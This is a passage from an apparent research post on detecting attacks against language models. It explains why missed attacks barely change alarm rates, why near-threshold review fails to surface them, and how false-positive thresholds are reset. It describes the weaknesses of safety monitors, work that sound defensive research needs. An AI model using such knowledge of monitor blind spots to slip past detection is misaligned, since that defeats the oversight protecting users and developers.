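Missed attacks are much harder to notice. If the detection rate drops from 80% to zero while attacks remain one in 10,000 interactions, the overall alarm rate falls from 1.008% to 1.000%. Detecting that reliably would take about 14 million interactions, during which the false-positive rate would have to stay constant to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. The developer also can't find the missed attacks by reviewing interactions that scored just below the threshold. In Biswas's tests, the missed attacks had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, well below thresholds that were already very low.

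The developer therefore also needs to label some unflagged traffic, but if one interaction in 10,000 is an attack, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only one attack on average. *Regime-Conditional Verification* uses labelled cases to update its system and permanently assigns each one to either training or calibration.

Resetting the false-alarm threshold takes far less data, although a small sample brings back some optimism. If the threshold is set on 300 benign prompts from the new source with a 1% budget, the expected false-positive rate is 4/301, or 1.3%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Karne's thresholds, set on 10,000 prompts from a different collection, gave false-positive rates of 2.0% to 3.6%.
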